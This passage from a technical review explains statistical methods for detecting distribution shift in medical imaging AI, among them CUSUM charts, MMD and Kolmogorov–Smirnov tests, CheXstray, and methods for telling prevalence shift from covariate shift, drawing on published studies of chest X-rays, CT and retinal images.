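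A correction for testing many features does not account for repeating the test every day. A department that tests daily at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. If each test uses the last 30 days of scans, successive windows share 29 days, so false alarms tend to fall on consecutive days.

### The 2018 comparison of shift tests

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of reducing the dimensionality of images before testing for shift, and later medical studies adopted several of these methods. They simulated shifts in the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adding noise, rotating and moving images, removing examples of one class or making adversarial changes. The table gives the share of shifts detected at the 5% level with different numbers of new images.

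| Numbers compared | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Untrained autoencoder features | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Trained autoencoder features | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Classifier probabilities | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 0.28 | 0.55 | – |
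| Untrained autoencoder features | MMD | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
| Trained autoencoder features | MMD | 0.38 | 0.59 | – |
| Classifier probabilities | MMD | 0.35 | 0.50 | – |

The best overall method applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the probabilities from an ordinary classifier, which a hospital with a diagnostic model already has. With MMD, autoencoder features did better. But an autoencoder with random weights did about as well as a trained one, so learning to reproduce normal images did not help here.

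Averages over many kinds of shift hide large differences in detection rates. With classifier probabilities, the test detected the strongest rotations and movements 70% of the time from 100 images, but faint noise only 10% of the time from 10,000. For a prevalence shift, created by removing examples of one class, the detection rate was 7% with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. Shifts that altered only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a detector for single outliers may suit those better.

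The tests even found a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, but this real difference doesn't harm the classifier. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, the team trained a second classifier to tell new images from old. An expert then labels the images this classifier most confidently identifies as new, and developers test the diagnostic model on them. This takes far fewer labels than checking the whole batch.

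### Control charts and the cumulative sum

Hospitals can borrow control charts from manufacturing. A control chart plots a summary, such as the day's average score, and raises an alarm when that value leaves a set range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the design problem as detecting important changes as quickly as possible while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate.

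The three-sigma chart sets its limits three standard deviations on either side of the usual average. If daily averages follow a normal distribution, it gives a false alarm about once every 370 days. The chart is slow to detect small shifts, taking 44 days on average to raise an alarm when the daily average moves by one standard deviation of its usual variation.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead of judging each day separately. For upward shifts, it calculates

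Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k)

where xᵢ is the value on day i, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. A second sum does the same for downward shifts. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds h. Common settings are k = σ/2 and h = 4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the plotted values.

Suppose eight daily values lie 0.3, −0.5, 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.6 standard deviations from normal. None is near the three-sigma limit. The running sum in CUSUM stays at 0 for two days, then rises to 0.7, 1.0, 2.0, 2.6, 3.0 and 4.1, triggering an alarm on day eight. But CUSUM also raises more false alarms than the three-sigma limit, about one every 168 days with these settings.

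In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, a preprint of the FDA-led study described earlier, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) applied both charts to simulated 60-day streams of 100 images a day. They scored each image by comparing its features with the average features of the training images. In one stream, which was meant to contain only axial CT slices, the share of slices in other planes rose from 0–1% in the first month to 3–5% in the second. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-sigma chart did so on day 37, but its later values returned to the normal range.

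In a stream of chest X-rays, the share of other image types rose to 2–4%. CUSUM detected this after one day, while the daily averages moved towards the three-sigma limit without crossing it. CUSUM also responded quickly when children's radiographs began to appear among adults', but it had already raised several false alarms. The children's collection included patients up to age 18, whose radiographs can look like adults'.

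The comparison may have put the three-sigma chart at a disadvantage. Zamzmi and colleagues say they set its limits from the variation among individual images. An average of 100 independent images varies only a tenth as much, so if they applied the same limits to daily averages, the limits were ten times too wide.

The CT results also show why counting flagged scans may not be enough. The single-image detector flagged 98.0% of slices in the wrong plane but also about 15% of normal ones. With 100 slices a day, the expected number of flags would rise from roughly 16 to 18 or 19 after the change, an increase smaller than the ordinary day-to-day variation. The average distance can be more informative because it also depends on how far the wrong slices lie from normal.

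The choice of features mattered more than the choice of chart. Autoencoder features detected only 1.4% of the CT slices in the wrong plane. Features from a network trained on labelled axial and non-axial slices detected 98.0%, but that training data included examples of the fault to be detected. For the X-rays, the team assumed that the faults were not known in advance. Autoencoder features detected 92.1% of the foreign images. A network trained to separate healthy from abnormal chests did better, with a sensitivity of 98.4% for other image types and 85.4% for children's X-rays in the published version by Zamzmi and colleagues.

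### CheXstray's combined measure

In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) combined three sources of information into one measure of drift, which is a gradual or sudden change in a stream over time. They used each file's metadata (such as the patient's age and sex, the view and the scanner settings), the latent vectors of a VAE, and the predicted probabilities of a DenseNet-121 for ten chest findings.

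Their stream came from PadChest, which retains the order in which patients had their scans. They trained the VAE and fine-tuned the classifier on images from 2007 to 2012, used 2013 as the reference and treated the 11,509 images from 2014 as newly arriving. Each day, the program compared the previous 30 days with the reference, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for continuous values and the chi-square statistic for categories such as view type.

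These statistics have different scales, so the program standardises each before adding them:

drift = Σ αᵢ (ψᵢ − ζᵢ) / ηᵢ

Here ψᵢ is a statistic for the current window, and ζᵢ and ηᵢ are its mean and standard deviation in 2013. If a statistic averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01 and is now 0.09, it contributes four units before weighting. The weight αᵢ is the strength of the statistic's correlation with the classifier's AUROC on validation images, including deliberately difficult ones. Soin and colleagues reverse the sign and call the result concordance, so a lower value means more drift.

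In one test, they added side views to a stream meant for a frontal-view model. AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and concordance fell to about −4. When they removed the frontal images, AUROC fell to about 0.75 and concordance to about −8. In another test, they removed the metadata and added three children's radiographs for every adult one. Concordance fell sharply, but the AUROC for pneumonia fell less. They still consider an alarm appropriate in this case, because regulators do not usually clear such models for children.

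The unaltered 2014 stream showed no visible deterioration, so the only shifts in the study were those the team introduced. These were large and therefore easier to detect than most real shifts. Concordance has no built-in false-alarm rate because the team found p-values too noisy and used the raw statistics instead. Choosing the weights requires labelled images on which the model performs badly, and the best weights may differ for a fault that those images do not include.

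### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a real shift. They studied 239,235 chest radiographs taken before and after the disease reached a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They compared the average AUROC of a classifier for 14 findings with MMD tests on autoencoder features, on the classifier's outputs and on both together.

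The average AUROC hardly changed during the first wave, so a hospital that tracked only that average would have missed the shift. The combined test detected one shift at the start of the wave and another at the end, both after a delay. The pandemic probably changed who came for an X-ray as well as what their lungs looked like, so the experiment does not show that the test detected the disease itself.

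The team also created artificial shifts by raising the share of particular patients, with 4,000 images in each of the reference and new sets. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase in inpatients or in patients over 65. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. Younger patients were rare in the collection, which might make an increase easier to detect, but rarity would not explain why the test was more sensitive to inpatients, the largest patient class, than to outpatients. The test was nearly as sensitive with classifier outputs alone as with outputs and autoencoder features together.

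The test needed many images to detect a shift. With 4,000 images, it reached significance when the share of male patients rose by 40%, but with 500, the p-value never fell below 0.1, whatever the size of the increase. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000. The p-values were not corrected for repeated testing, and a correction would have delayed detection further.

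Averaging over findings can also conceal a loss of performance. When the team raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the average measures changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more. Tracking each finding separately can reveal these changes, although rarer findings take longer to accumulate enough cases.

### Subgroup shifts in retinal images

A subgroup shift occurs when patients or image types already in the reference set become more or less common. In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) define it as a change in distribution in which every new image still lies within the range of the old ones. A perfect single-scan detector could therefore accept every image and miss the shift.

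Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested three ways of detecting these shifts on 130,486 retinal photographs from several hospitals. They first trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Its sensitivity for disease that needs referral ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. The lowest figure is uncertain because it comes from a group with only 261 test images, but the range shows why a change in the patient mix might matter.

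One method applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to the grading network's outputs. Another used MMD with a kernel that a neural network had learned from both sets. The third, a classifier-based test, trained a network to tell reference images from new ones and checked it on images held back from training. If both sets come from the same distribution, the network can only guess. With enough images, even accuracy slightly above chance can be evidence of a shift. A classifier that correctly identifies 275 of 500 held-out images, half from each set, is of little use for judging a single scan, but guessing would do at least as well only about 1.4% of the time.

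The classifier-based test did best overall. The table gives its detection rate after training on 1,000 images, for different numbers of test images.

| What changed | 30 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of other diseases | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ethnicity | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Image quality | 0.29 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Sex | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The learned kernel detected only 42% of the image-quality shifts with 500 test images. When the team added photographs of lower quality than any in the reference set, all three methods detected the shift with far fewer images. This supports the distinction between subgroup shifts and shifts that contain outliers.

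Besides the test images, the classifier needs new images to train on. It had to train on 30,000 images to detect a change in patient sex 79% of the time. Missing that shift would probably have done little harm, since the grading network's sensitivity was 0.66 for both sexes. The presence of other diseases mattered more, since sensitivity was 0.82 in patients who had them and 0.58 in those who did not. The test detected this shift easily.

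### Telling prevalence shift from covariate shift

After an alarm, the hospital has to choose a remedy. Suppose the disease affects 10% of patients, but a new scanner makes images look more diseased, and the prevalence estimated from the model's outputs rises to 20%. If staff mistake this for a real rise in prevalence, the standard correction multiplies each patient's odds of disease by (0.20/0.80)/(0.10/0.90), or 2.25. This raises a predicted probability of 20% to 36%, although the 20% may already have been too high.

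Roschewitz and colleagues found that prevalence shift and covariate shift are best detected by different tests. Their output-based test applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the diagnostic model's probabilities, and their feature-based test applies MMD to features from a separate network. The output-based test was much better at detecting prevalence shift, which the feature-based test detected in fewer than half of cases on average. Feature-based tests were better for covariate shift. On mammograms from 250 examinations, tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80% of scanner changes, compared with 25% for the output-based test. On chest X-rays, the output-based test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women.

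The best features came from self-supervised networks, which are trained without labels. The diagnostic model's own features were less sensitive to subtle shifts, probably because training had led it to ignore details that do not affect the diagnosis. A self-supervised network trained only on everyday photographs did as well as one trained on medical images, and sometimes better, so a hospital could download an existing network.

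The method identifies the type of shift in these steps:

1. It runs both tests and applies a Bonferroni correction. If neither is significant, it reports no shift.
2. It estimates how common each diagnosis is in the new scans from the model's outputs, without any new labels.
3. It resamples the labelled reference set to match that estimate. If the estimate is 20% and the reference set has 10%, diseased reference images become twice as common.
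4. It compares the features again. If the difference has disappeared, the cause was prevalence shift.
5. If the difference remains, covariate shift is present. The method then compares the outputs again. If they differed before resampling but no longer do, it reports both shifts, and otherwise covariate shift alone.

The team tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. With 500 new images, the method identified prevalence shift correctly 85% of the time on average. It identified scanner or site changes correctly 89% of the time, with 250 examinations for the mammograms. Mixed shifts were harder to identify, and accuracy reached 85% with 1,000 images. When both scanner and prevalence changed, accuracy was only 77% on PadChest and 79% on the mammograms. Errors are expected in such cases because a scanner that distorts the model's outputs also distorts the prevalence estimate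 the method relies on.

The method does not distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, since it counts both as covariate shift. Scan metadata could help tell them apart. Unlike the classifier-based test, the method does not need a new network for each batch, which makes it more practical for continuous monitoring.

### Alarms that do not indicate harm

A more sensitive test is also more likely to detect changes that don't matter. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this with two public chest X-ray classifiers in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. A classifier's last layer turns its features into logits, and some changes to the features cancel out in that step. For example, if a logit is the sum of two features, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves it unchanged. The team made changes of this kind, so the outputs stayed the same apart from rounding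 errors. An MMD test on the features raised an alarm in all six experiments, while an MMD test on the logits raised no alarms.

They also altered the images in 30 ways, changing brightness, blur, noise and other properties. The feature test flagged 97% of these changes and the logit test 52%. They mainly measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer, coded as 0 or 1. Estimating the increase in Brier score from the change in average predicted probability gave an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 when they assumed the average harm seen with other types of change. The feature tests did no better than that assumption.

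The feature-based MMD, however, predicted losses in AUROC most accurately. One reason is that AUROC depends only on how patients rank, so a change that raises every probability can worsen the Brier score and leave AUROC intact. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of failure it wants to detect before choosing a warning signal.

All these changes were artificial, and both classifiers fell below the AUROC of 0.75 that the study itself required. In a follow-up with two newer network designs, both above 0.75, feature tests again raised alarms when the outputs had not changed. The low quality of the first two classifiers is therefore unlikely to explain that result.

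### Generative and energy scores in a stream

In these studies, generative models and autoencoders supplied features. None of the studies monitored a likelihood, a reconstruction error or an energy score over time. Soin and colleagues chose the VAE's latent vector over its reconstruction error because a vector holds more information than a single number. Kore and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues also tested autoencoder features.

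Likelihood may be more useful for monitoring than for judging single scans. A two-sample test can detect a difference in either direction, so a batch of foreign images with unusually high likelihoods would still trigger an alarm.

Because the energy score depends only on the logits, an energy monitor would have missed all six of the altered-feature experiments by Badea and colleagues. It would probably also miss many of the scanner changes that barely affect a model's outputs. It could still add information to a monitor based on softmax probabilities, because a shift that lowered all the logits equally would change the energy but not the probabilities.

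For covariate shift, the strongest evidence favours self-supervised features, and for prevalence shift it favours the model's outputs.

### Surveillance after a device goes on sale

A medical device's manufacturer is mainly responsible for monitoring it. Koch and colleagues report that in 2024 manufacturers had to carry out post-market surveillance, which means checking that a device in use still performs as it did when they validated it. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation had made these requirements stricter. For the United States, Koch and colleagues point to guiding principles for good machine-learning practice and to predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer specifies changes to a model in advance. They propose shift tests as one component of surveillance, but do not say that either jurisdiction required a particular test.

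In 2022, Soin and colleagues warned that the US device approval process could discourage monitoring, because a manufacturer that changed its model in response to drift might have to apply for approval again. They recommended pausing a model that shows significant drift while staff audit its performance and look for the cause.
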